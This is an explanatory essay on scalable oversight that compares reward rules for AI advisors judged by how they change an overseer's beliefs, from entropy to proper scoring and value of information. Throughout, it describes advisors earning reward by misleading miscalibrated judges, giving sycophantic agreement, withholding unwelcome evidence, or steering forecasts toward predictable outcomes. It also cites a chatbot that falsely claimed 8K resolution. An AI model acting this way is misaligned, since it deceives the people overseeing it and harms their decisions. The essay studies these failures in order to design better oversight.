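# Rewarding AI Advisors for Reducing an Overseer's Uncertainty

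## The question and the terms it needs

An AI advisor is a system that gives a person, or a weaker AI model, answers, evidence or arguments on questions the recipient cannot settle alone. Developers train such systems largely by reinforcement learning, in which each output receives a numerical reward and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Someone has to decide what the reward measures, which is hard when the system knows more than the person setting it. The field that works on this problem is *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that stays effective after they reach broadly human-level performance. One idea in the field is to reward the advisor for reducing its overseer's uncertainty, or more broadly for how its advice changes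 the overseer's beliefs. This reward can be given immediately, without waiting for facts that can take years to emerge, but it can also reward persuasive falsehoods.

A supplier offers a hospital purchasing manager a new wound dressing and claims that it will lower the infection rate on her wards. She has no clinical training and gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. She asks an AI advisor, which writes two pages on trial design and bacterial films that she can follow but cannot check. After reading them, she raises her estimate to 90%. The developer wants to train the advisor on this exchange and needs a reward for it today, but a trial of the dressing won't report for a year. If she buys the dressing for every ward, the trial may lose its comparison group and never report, and nobody would learn whether the advice was right.

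Bowman and colleagues use a similar case from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a group of non-clinicians tries to get only sound medical advice out of a language model. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, including plenty that is outdated or debunked, and the group is not allowed to consult a doctor or the literature. Experts judge the result at the end of Cotra's exercise, but the manager has nobody to do that.

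### Why a rating given today pays for belief

Today, an advisor's reward is usually based on the manager's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the advisor is trained with those predictions as its reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time rates it as correct, and what the reward model predicts. Training raises the predicted rating, which tracks the human rating, but the human rating tracks correctness only as far as the evaluator can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

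The manager gives her rating before there is an infection rate to measure, so the rating depends on what she believes at the time, and the advisor's two pages have just shaped those beliefs. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if annotators cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *foresight value* of a conversation from its *hindsight value*. The foresight value is the utility a person expects from the conversation, averaged over her own beliefs about the world once it is over. The hindsight value is the same utility averaged over a belief that the designers can keep independent of what the AI told her. A rating given immediately after the conversation measures foresight value, so an advisor can raise its rating either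 by bringing about a better outcome or by making her more optimistic without changing the outcome, and the rating doesn't show which of these happened.

They measured the gap with a shopping chatbot that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. During training, a larger language model played the customer and gave feedback before learning how the purchase turned out. One bot trained this way told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. They then recruited 200 people, half of whom used a bot trained on immediate feedback. Those users rated it 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding what to buy, and 2.65 once they knew whether the product met their requirement. Their regret rate was 64%. Their true utility averaged −0.16, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing, which scores 0. The immediate ratings were not significantly correlated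 with true utility. The setup is contrived, and the customer has no other way to inspect the goods, but the manager is in much the same position with her dressing.

Training would mostly average out random errors in ratings, but not errors that consistently favour one kind of response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this problem for sycophancy, the habit of affirming what a user already believes even when it is false. In the paper's analysis, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the response's reward and *β* is how hard training pushes. For small *β*, the rate at which the model endorses a false belief changes by about *β* times the covariance between endorsement and reward across the original model's responses. So if replies that agree with the belief score slightly higher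 on average than replies that correct it, even light training increases agreement. The change also scales with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the original model agreed, so it is small when that model almost never endorsed the belief. In the paper's experiments, such reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration considered.

It is less settled how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Wen and colleagues reported that in one setup it raised human approval of a model's answers to reading questions by 9.4 percentage points while barely changing how many were correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then found two faults in the code. It never gave the reward model the stories that the questions were about, and it cut the advisor's copies so short that about 86–88% of the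 examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they fixed both faults in that one setup and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking (reward going up while correctness goes down) disappeared. When they used the newer model but still cut the stories short, accuracy stayed close to chance.

They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. The original figures are therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general. But the re-run suggests that how much of the reward goes to truth depends heavily on what the advisor and whoever scores it can find out, and the manager can find out very little.

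### Judges, advisors and the ways they talk

The *advisor* is the AI that gives a judge evidence, arguments or answers. The *judge* is the person or weaker model whose beliefs the advice should improve and whose verdict determines the advisor's reward. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, which may become available late, only in test settings, or never. Most experiments in this field use questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge, so researchers can see how often the judge is wrong, which nobody could do in real use.

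The judge's *prior* belief is the probability she gives a claim before the advice, and her *posterior* belief is the probability she gives it afterwards. Experimenters measure both by asking the judge. Michael and colleagues had judges state their probabilities before any argument and again on each turn. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected probabilities before and after a conversation with a model.

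A judge's beliefs are *calibrated* when her confidence in claims matches how often they are true. For example, four in five of the claims to which she assigns 80% probability are true. Calibration is a property of many judgments, so it can't be measured from one exchange about a wound dressing. If the manager stayed calibrated whatever an advisor told her, nine in ten of the claims she ended up believing with 90% confidence would be true, and rewarding advisors for her confidence would mostly reward truth. But training against her verdicts selects for the claims and phrasings on which her calibration fails. Earning reward by exploiting a judge's errors instead of doing the task well is called *judge hacking*.

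In *consultancy*, one advisor argues to a judge for one answer, with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline and assigned the advisor the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues use the same design with language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They describe it as a simulation of worst-case RLHF, in which the feedback cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. Unlike the advisor, however, the chatbot is not assigned the wrong answer half the time.

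Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes the scheme of that name, in which the advisor chooses which side of a yes-or-no question to argue for. The advisor writes a justification for its answer, the judge reads both and states how likely the answer is to be correct, and that probability is the advisor's reward. Roger argues that when the truth is easier to argue for than the falsehood, even a scheming advisor gets more reward by arguing for the truth. When the falsehood is more convincing, the same training produces an advisor that picks the falsehood. He calls the scheme "almost regular instruction-tuning RLHF", except that a real reward model usually rewards other things besides convincingness and may have memorised some of the true answers.

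Kenton and colleagues have since used the name more loosely, for any advisor that picks its own side, whether or not anyone has trained it to convince, and Recchia and colleagues follow them. The looser version is a much easier test. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) let Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any such training, choose its side on a sample of grade-school maths problems, and it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. That result is little evidence of which side it would choose after long training on a judge's approval.

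In *debate*, two advisors argue against each other before the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

### Six things one could pay for

A protocol settles who talks to whom. It leaves open what the advisor earns, and there are at least six candidates.

1. The advisor's answer is correct. Somebody checks the answer against the ground truth, so this rule needs ground truth. It is how developers train models on mathematics and code, where unit tests or an answer key do the checking. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, contrast such work with "fuzzy" tasks, among them alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy, for which no easy and objective check exists. The judge's beliefs play no part in this rule. An advisor can earn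 full marks and leave her as unsure as before.

2. The judge agrees with the advisor. The reward is the probability she gives to whichever answer the advisor argued for, and it needs no ground truth. Open consultancy pays this, and so does the debate of Michael and colleagues, where a debater's score rises with the judge's final probability on that debater's answer. RLHF comes close to it whenever the rater cannot check.

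3. The judge's entropy falls. *Entropy* measures in bits how uncertain a probability distribution is, from 1 bit for a fair coin down to 0 for certainty. The rule needs her prior and posterior and no ground truth. It takes "reducing the overseer's uncertainty" at its word. In one of Recchia and colleagues' studies, people grew more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong. An entropy reward could have paid for that.

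4. The judge's belief moves. The reward is the size of the shift in either direction, again with no ground truth. A proposal called market making, which Bowman and colleagues describe as a derivative of debate, has a single advisor produce the arguments that change the judge's belief the most at each turn. For a judge who starts at 50%, any movement also lowers entropy. With a judge who starts out confident the two rules can disagree: talking her down from 90% to 50% is a large movement and a rise in entropy.

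5. The judge's score on the true answer rises. This takes a *proper scoring rule*, a payment for a stated probability that is highest on average when the forecaster states her true belief. One scores the prior and the posterior against the outcome and pays the advisor the difference, the *score gain*. The rule needs ground truth. Michael and colleagues already scored their judges on the probability they gave the correct answer, less a small charge for each extra round. Score gain would put the advisor under the same kind of incentive as the judge.

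6. The judge's score rises when one measures it against a later, better-informed belief. That belief might be her own after a year of using the dressing, or the view of a panel that has studied it. The rule needs no ground truth. It does need a later belief that really is better informed, and that the advisor had no hand in forming. Liang and colleagues come nearest to it in practice: they collect feedback after the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome, though what they collect is a rating and not a probability.

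### What each rule pays when the claim is false

The manager's confidence in a yes-or-no claim rose from 50% to 90% after an advisor argued for yes. If the dressing works, the first five rules reward the advisor, and the sixth does too if the later belief firmly favors yes.

Suppose instead that the dressing does nothing. The reward for a correct answer drops to zero. Score gain becomes negative, since she was closer to the truth at 50% than she is at 90%. Agreement, entropy and belief movement give the same reward as they would for a true claim, because they are calculated without any information about the dressing. Even if the truth is discovered later, those rewards stay the same unless someone goes back and changes them.

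Whether the sixth rule rewards the falsehood depends on how the manager arrived at her later belief. If an independent review has brought her down to 10%, the advisor loses by having talked her up, and even a return to 50% would count against it. But if she has only reread the same two pages and is still at 90%, the rule rewards the advisor for the falsehood, just a year later.

A reward rule can favour honesty even if it sometimes rewards false claims. Training depends on how much more reward an advisor gets for arguing for the truth than for the falsehood, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use this as their main measure. In their illustration, a judge ends up 80% confident in the advisor's answer when the advisor is truthful and 60% confident when it lies. Rewarding the advisor when the judge agrees with it would therefore reward the lie, but it would reward the truth more.

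They also describe the opposite case, a protocol called OpenTrust, where the advisor picks any answer and the judge always believes it completely. With today's fairly truthful models, that judge would be right most of the time and more accurate than many careful judges. But the advisor would get the highest score for every answer, including the false ones.

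## How belief changes can be scored, and what each score rewards

Computing a score gain requires grading the manager's probabilities once the trial's results are in. The most obvious grade is the *linear score*, which is the probability she gave to whatever turned out true, so a stated 90% scores 0.9 if the dressing works and 0.1 if it doesn't. This score rewards exaggeration. If she believes 70%, her average score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for stating 70% and 0.7 for stating 100%, so she does best by claiming a certainty she doesn't have. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that the linear score fails despite its intuitive appeal.

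A proper scoring rule is *strictly proper* if every statement other than the forecaster's true belief has a lower expected score, so that none can tie with it. Marking yes-or-no answers right or wrong is proper but not strictly proper, since a manager who believes 70% expects the same mark whether she states 51% or 99%. The log and Brier scores are strictly proper. The log score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, taken here in base 2 so that the unit is the bit. The Brier score is minus the squared distance between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors on both answers, which doubles every figure below.)

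| Stated probability | Log score if true | Log score if false | Brier score if true | Brier score if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 90% | −0.152 | −3.322 | −0.01 | −0.81 |
| 99% | −0.014 | −6.644 | −0.0001 | −0.98 |

To see why honesty is best, let *q* be the probability she believes and *p* the one she states. Her expected Brier score is −*q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to −*q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)². Her statement affects only the second term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and negative otherwise. Her expected log score is *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Up to a constant factor, its slope in *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive below *q* and negative above it, so this score is also highest at *p* = *q*. The two scores differ most near certainty. A false claim held at 100% scores −1 under Brier and −∞ under the log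 score.

### The convex curve behind every proper score

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described a general recipe for such scores, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave it a rigorous form. Let *G*(*p*) be the score that a forecaster who believes *p* expects when she states it honestly. Apart from technical conditions, a rule is proper exactly when *G* is convex, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl or runs straight, and the payments are

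*S*(*p*, true) = *G*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*G*′(*p*)

*S*(*p*, false) = *G*(*p*) − *p* *G*′(*p*)

where *G*′ is the slope. These are the two ends of a tangent line. Draw the curve from 0 to 1, lay a ruler against it at *p*, and read off the ruler's height at 1 for a true claim and at 0 for a false one. Someone who believes *q* but states *p* expects the ruler's height at *q*. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so she can't expect more than *G*(*q*), which she gets by being honest.

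For the Brier score, *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*). For the log score, *G*(*p*) = *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is minus the entropy. Each proper score therefore has its own measure of uncertainty, which is how badly an honest forecaster expects to do, and for the log score that measure is entropy. This is the best argument for rewarding an advisor for reducing entropy. If the manager's beliefs are sound, her expected log score can be calculated from her entropy without waiting for the trial.

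### When a fall in entropy equals a gain in score

The argument works only if the judge is calibrated. Suppose the advice moves her from a prior of *q* to a posterior of *p*. Because she is calibrated, a fraction *p* of the claims to which she now assigns probability *p* are true. Her new log score on those claims therefore averages *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is −*H*(*p*), where *H* is entropy. Averaged over all the posteriors the advice might produce, her new score is the negative of the expected posterior entropy. Her prior was calibrated too, so a fraction *q* of all the claims are true and her old score averages −*H*(*q*). The expected score gain is *H*(*q*) minus the expected posterior entropy, which is the expected fall in entropy.

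The manager moved from 50%, where entropy is 1 bit, to 90%, where it is 0.469 bits, so her entropy fell by 0.531 bits. Her log score rose by 0.848 if the claim is true and fell by 2.322 if it is false. If she is calibrated, the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits. Under the Brier score, her uncertainty *p*(1 − *p*) fell by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09, and her expected score rose by the same amount.

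*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses a similar condition, calling a model *entropy calibrated* if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss, which is minus its average log score on real text. The paper cites earlier work in which the two matched at first, but entropy per step rose away from log loss as the generated text got longer. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate because the model takes its own output as input. Although this work studied generated text rather than verdicts on claims, it gives a reason to check a language-model judge's calibration before trusting its entropy.

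### Confidence that outruns accuracy

Suppose only 60% of the claims to which the manager assigns 90% probability are true. The entropy reward is still 0.531 bits, but her expected score gain is 0.6 × 0.848 − 0.4 × 2.322 = −0.420 bits, so she would have done better to ignore the advisor and stay at 50%.

By the log score, the advice has made her worse off if fewer than about 73% of the claims she believes at 90% are true. Under Brier the threshold is 70%, so switching to the milder score barely helps. The mismatch grows if the advisor raises her confidence in the same claims to 99%, with the entropy reward rising to 0.919 bits and the expected score gain dropping to −1.67. For a judge who starts at 50%, the entropy reward exceeds the expected score gain by (*p* − *r*) log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *r* is the fraction of claims that are true. This gap grows with both her overconfidence and how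 extreme her belief is.

Some evidence suggests that pushing entropy down directly damages calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied models trained on problems with checkable answers, using an extra reward term that either preserved the model's entropy or lowered it. Lowering it made overconfidence and miscalibration worse than ordinary training did, and preserving it reduced both. The entropy was that of the model in training, so the result is little direct evidence about a separate judge. But calibration suffered even though the reward also depended on correct answers, which is a bad sign for the entropy reward.

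### The penalty on justified doubt

An entropy reward also penalizes a correct advisor when the judge ought to become less sure. Suppose the manager is 95% sure of a claim that is in fact false, and an advisor shows her that the supporting trial lost half its patients. She drops to 50%. Her entropy rises from 0.286 bits to 1, so the advisor loses 0.714 bits of reward. But the probability she gives the truth rises from 5% to 50%, which raises her log score by 3.32 bits.

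Calibration doesn't remove this problem, because entropy reduction and expected score gain are equal only on average, not for each piece of advice. For example, suppose a calibrated judge starts at 80%. Two times in three, reassuring evidence moves her to 95%, and otherwise the evidence moves her down to 50%. The entropy reward is +0.436 bits for reassurance and −0.278 for doubt, while the expected score gain is 0.136 for reassurance and 0.322 for doubt. Both average 0.198 bits, but the entropy reward favors reassurance and the expected score gain favors doubt.

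An advisor that chooses what evidence to pass on can exploit the difference. Suppose it withholds the unwelcome evidence, and the judge infers nothing from its silence and stays at 80%. The advisor's average entropy reward rises from 0.198 to 0.290 bits, while the judge's average score gain falls from 0.198 to 0.090. The entropy reward here favors withholding evidence, even though every statement the advisor made was true and the judge was calibrated whenever she heard all the evidence.

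### Paying for movement pays for detours

Rewarding belief movement removes the penalty on doubt, but it makes the reward depend on the steps a belief takes to reach its final value. Suppose an advisor has a full proof of whether the dressing works, and the manager starts at 50%. If the advisor gives her the proof at once, she goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 0.5. If it first gives her a partial hint that takes her to 75% or 25%, she moves by 0.25, and the proof then moves her again. If she is calibrated, the proof moves her from 75% up by 0.25 three times in four and down by 0.75 otherwise, an average of 0.375. The average is the same from 25%. The total movement therefore averages 0.625, so giving the hint first increases the advisor's reward by 25%, although the manager ends up with the same knowledge.

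Finer splitting earns more still. If the advisor could release its evidence in noisy crumbs that each moved her by one percentage point, she would take 2,500 steps on average to reach certainty, for a total movement of 25. That is fifty times the reward for the same proof, from a judge who makes no mistakes at all. (Paul Christiano's objection to paying for each change of mind also concerns small pieces of evidence.)

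Squared movement avoids this flaw. The single jump earns 0.5² = 0.25. The staged version earns 0.0625 for the hint and an average of 0.1875 for the proof, and the 2,500 small steps earn 0.0001 each, so both also total 0.25. The totals match because a calibrated judge's expected next change is zero, which makes the cross terms between steps average to zero. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves more generally that, for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, expected squared movement equals the expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*). The paper also notes that this result fails for summed distances.

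Their theorem can be used to detect a badly calibrated judge without knowing any answers, by checking whether her beliefs move more than her uncertainty falls. They tried this check on more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the theorem allows. A reward for squared movement would therefore have been too high for these people even with no advisor trying to exploit them. The check also automatically passes any move that starts at 50%, so the manager's jump to 90% would pass even if the claim were nonsense.

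*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) extends the comparison to four rewards for a change of belief. It studies an agent that explores an unknown environment and earns reward as its own beliefs change, but the arithmetic is the same for a Bayesian judge whose evidence someone else picks. The sixteen possible worlds are the outcomes of four fair coin flips. One action reveals all four flips at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time.

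| Reward for each update | Four flips at once | Three flips in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information: Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier: Σ (*p* − *q*)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger: Σ (√*p* − √*q*)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute: Σ \|*p* − *q*\| | 1.88 | 3 |

*q* and *p* are the probabilities of a world before and after the update, and the sums run over all sixteen worlds. The Hellinger and absolute rewards are higher for the action that leaves the agent knowing less. They remain higher for that action when later rewards are discounted by up to 10% per step. This is worse than the splitting problem above, where the judge at least ended up with the full proof.

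Viteri and colleagues also prove when this can't happen. If there are finitely many worlds, each with some prior probability, and a reward's expected total equals the expected change in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs, then a way of acting that gathers strictly more evidence always has a higher expected total. The information and Brier rewards meet these conditions, and their convex functions also generate the log and Brier scores in Savage's recipe. In line with this, Gneiting and Raftery report a 1985 result by Nau that, for continuous quantities, no proper scoring rule ranks forecasts by their absolute or Hellinger distance from the truth.

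The theorem assumes a finite set of worlds. In another of the paper's examples, an alarm rings after an unknown delay or never, and the agent can inspect the machine at the start to learn whether it will ever ring. With no discounting, the information reward totals two bits whether or not the agent inspects, because an agent that only watches eventually becomes nearly certain. With any discounting, the reward favours inspection. The Hellinger and absolute rewards favour inspection with or without discounting, but they come with no guarantee of giving the right result in general.

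When the answer is known, an advisor rewarded for score gain can't increase its total reward by leading the judge to the same final belief by a longer route. The gains from successive steps add up to the final score minus the first one, whatever happened in between. Market scoring rules use the same property to pay a series of forecasters.

### Training on score gain when the answer is known

Two training methods from 2026 use a version of score gain, though in both the beliefs belong to the model in training and not to an overseer. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) describe one, ΔBelief-RL, in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*. They trained small language models to play 20 Questions, in which the player tries to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. The trainers know the word, so after each answer they can measure the probability the player assigns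 to that word. They reward the question by the change in the logarithm of this probability. The player also earns a reward for guessing the word and loses some for repeating itself or taking too many turns.

Their 4-billion-parameter model found the secret word in 33.7% of test games, compared with 24.4% for the same model trained mainly on the final result and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than a hundred times larger, found it in 14.4%. Success rates also rose clearly without any training when the researchers sampled eight questions at each turn and asked the one that most raised the probability of the word. This method can't be used in a real game because it requires knowing the word, but the result suggests that the reward picks out good questions.

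ΔBelief-RL counts a fall in the probability of the right word as zero instead of subtracting it, so a player can earn more by lowering that probability before raising it. If the probability goes from 50% to 100% in one step, the player earns 1 bit. If it falls to 25% first and then rises to 100%, the player earns 2 bits. Auzina and colleagues chose this version because it trained most stably among those they compared, and the penalty for long games limits what a player could gain from such detours. An advisor free to write what it likes would have more scope to lower a judge's belief without penalty and then be rewarded for raising it again.

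Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, train models to search for documents before answering a question. They sample several answers with and without the retrieved text, group the answers that mean the same thing, and treat the share of probability in each group as the model's belief. Their theory section defines information gain as a fall in entropy, but they reward the rise in the log probability of the correct group instead, because entropy can also fall when the model becomes confident in a wrong answer.

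With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 34.6% across seven question-answering benchmarks, against 29.9% with the reward's weight set to zero. Every non-zero weight tested beat zero. But accuracy didn't rise steadily with the weight. In order of increasing weight, the scores were 32.7%, 31.5%, 34.6%, 30.4% and 32.0%, so the best setting's lead may be partly luck. The comparison tests whether the reward helps, but it doesn't show how badly an entropy reward would have done.

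These results come from settings very different from the wound dressing example. The 20 Questions player only asks questions, which another model answers, and the search model only chooses what to look up. Neither writes the evidence that changes the belief, whereas the manager's advisor writes both pages. Score gain rewards the advisor for moving the manager toward a true conclusion, even if the argument is false. If the dressing works, an invented trial therefore gets as high a reward as a real one, provided she believes it.

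### Forecasts that change what they predict

Proper scoring assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which states it explicitly. Advice usually breaks the assumption, because the manager wants the forecast in order to act on it.

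The convex curve becomes a problem when the forecast can change the outcome, because the forecaster can then raise its expected score by making the outcome more predictable, whether or not anyone wants that outcome. An honest forecaster's expected log score is −1 bit on a fair coin, −0.469 bits on an event with a 90% probability, and 0 on a certainty.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when a patient's predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be accurate, because any forecast above 70% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which is as close to 90% as a forecast can be without the patient receiving the extra care.

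*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast affects its outcome, the report with the highest expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. For yes-or-no questions, a suitably designed score can bring the report and the belief as close together as desired, as long as the forecast's influence is bounded. The paper proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

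The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each course of action, and score the one for the action it takes. The forecasts could then affect the outcome only by changing which action the hospital takes. The best expected log score is −0.469 without care and −0.722 with it, because death without care is more predictable than survival with care. The forecaster therefore does best by honestly reporting a 90% risk of death without care and falsely reporting a higher risk with care. The hospital then withholds care, so the false forecast is never tested. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this for a single forecaster and a decision-maker who always takes the action that looks best.

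Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and paying each one its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the hospital toward a predictable outcome, because that raises everyone's score by the same amount. Lying also becomes risky. Suppose one forecaster reports a 95% risk if care is given and the other reports the true 20%. A hospital that acts on the more favourable forecast for each option will give the care, and the honest forecaster can expect to score 2.75 bits more than the other. Hudson proves that, under suitable decision rules, honest reporting is an equilibrium and the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that, among payment rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind achieve this.

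In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained forecasters whose reports affected which action a simulated user took. Under ordinary scoring, the forecasters became more accurate about the action the user chose. Their predictions about the other actions improved at first but then became much less accurate, and the user's results levelled off. Under joint scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. The main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but real advisors won't know them. The simulation relaxed this assumption a little by giving two copies of one model slightly different predictions. The method still worked, but two advisors could disagree much more about a new dressing.

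*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) extends the idea from forecasts to choosing what to tell a judge. It proves that no reward can generally get a single agent to identify the simplest set of outcomes that matters to a decision, but that a joint reward for two agents can do so in equilibrium. In a demonstration, models were shown images of handwritten digits and chose which pixels to reveal to a judge, which could classify the digits accurately from only a few pixels.

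Joint scoring cancels only the incentives that come from the score. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), an agent's report earns a proper score and also decides whether the agent gets permission to act. If an advisor believes 60% and approval requires 70%, reporting 70% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.1² = 0.01, so it will overstate whenever approval is worth more than that. The paper finds this distortion predictable enough that, with the right bar, the principal can approve exactly the cases it would have approved if every report were honest. In this example, if approval is worth 0.01, setting the bar at 80% results in approval for advisors that believe at least 70%. To set that bar, the principal has to know what approval is worth to the advisor.

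## What advice is worth to a decision

The log and Brier scores measure how accurate the manager's probabilities are, but she only needs those probabilities to decide whether to buy the dressing. Decision theorists value advice by how much it improves the decision. Ronald Howard set out this measure, the *value of information*, in 1966, using the example of a construction firm deciding how much to pay a spy for the lowest rival bid. The firm should pay at most the difference between the profit it can expect if it will know the rival bid before choosing its own and the profit it can expect from its best bid without the spy.

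Suppose that buying the dressing for every ward costs $60,000 and, if the dressing works, saves $100,000 in treating infections. Buying then gains $40,000 if the claim is true and loses $60,000 if it is false, so the manager should buy only if she thinks the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. If she starts at 50%, buying would lose $10,000 on average, so she doesn't buy. An advisor certain to tell her the truth would be worth $20,000, because half the time she would buy and gain $40,000, and otherwise she still wouldn't buy. A less reliable advisor's report might be equally likely to move her to 90% or to 10%. If she is calibrated, that report is worth $15,000, because half the time she moves to 90%, buys and expects to gain $30,000, and the other half she still doesn't buy.

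What a change of belief is worth to her depends on whether it crosses 60%, and entropy takes no account of that.

| Change in belief | Fall in entropy (bits) | Worth to her, by her new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.531 | $30,000 |
| 50% to 1% | 0.919 | $0 |
| 59% to 61% | 0.012 | $1,000 |
| 95% to 50% | −0.714 | $10,000 |

The largest fall in entropy is worth nothing because she wasn't going to buy anyway. The last change raises her entropy but stops her from making a purchase on which she now expects to lose $10,000.

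### Value before and after the advice

Let *s* be what the advisor tells her and *u*(*a*) the payoff from action *a*. Before she hears the advice, its value is

*V* = E[max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*) | *s*)] − max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*))

where the outer average runs over everything the advisor might say. This is the $15,000. (She cares only about average money. For people averse to risk, decision analysts use either the expected rise in utility or the highest price worth paying, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against the first for comparing decisions when risk attitude matters.)

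After she has heard the advice, its value is

*v* = E(*u*(new action) | *s*) − E(*u*(old action) | *s*)

which is $30,000 if she moved to 90% and nothing if she moved to 10%. For a calibrated judge, *v* averages out to *V*. But *v* is never negative, because she judges both actions by her new belief and the new action is the best one under that belief. Bad advice that she believes therefore looks useful or, at worst, harmless. What she actually gains is a third quantity, $40,000 if the dressing works and −$60,000 if it doesn't. If only 60% of the claims she holds at 90% are true, such purchases gain her nothing on average, though she values the advice behind each one at $30,000.

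A person who rates an AI's answer has already read it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) therefore treats human feedback as a report of *v*, which an advisor can raise by leaving out context that would weaken its claim. The paper proposes a marginal-value mechanism intended to give the evaluator fuller information. A persuasive message can't raise *V*, because *V* averages over all the messages the advisor might have sent. But to calculate *V*, the manager would have to know how often the advisor is right.

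### Sources that are better for every decision

*V* depends on the decision, and a developer training a general advisor won't know which decisions its users will face. However, in 1951 the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source is at least as valuable as another in every decision, whatever the prior, exactly when someone with the first source could imitate the second by adding noise. For example, a test that is right 90% of the time beats one that is right 80% of the time, because flipping one in eight of the first test's results at random reproduces the second.

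Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. A lenient reviewer approves every dressing that works and half of those that don't. A strict reviewer approves half of the dressings that work and none of the others. If the manager starts at 50%, each reviewer lowers her entropy by 0.311 bits on average. If buying costs $30,000 instead of $60,000, she would buy without advice. The lenient reviewer is then worth $7,500, because a rejection proves that the dressing fails. The strict reviewer is worth nothing, because a rejection still leaves her at 33%, which is enough to buy. At a price of $70,000, the strict reviewer is worth $7,500 and the lenient one is worth nothing. An entropy reward would give both reviewers the same average reward at either price.

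### Measures that match some decision

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of belief change valid if it could be the after-the-fact value *v* in some decision. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions. It must be zero when news doesn't change beliefs, it must never be negative, and its expected total over two pieces of news must not depend on the order in which they arrive.

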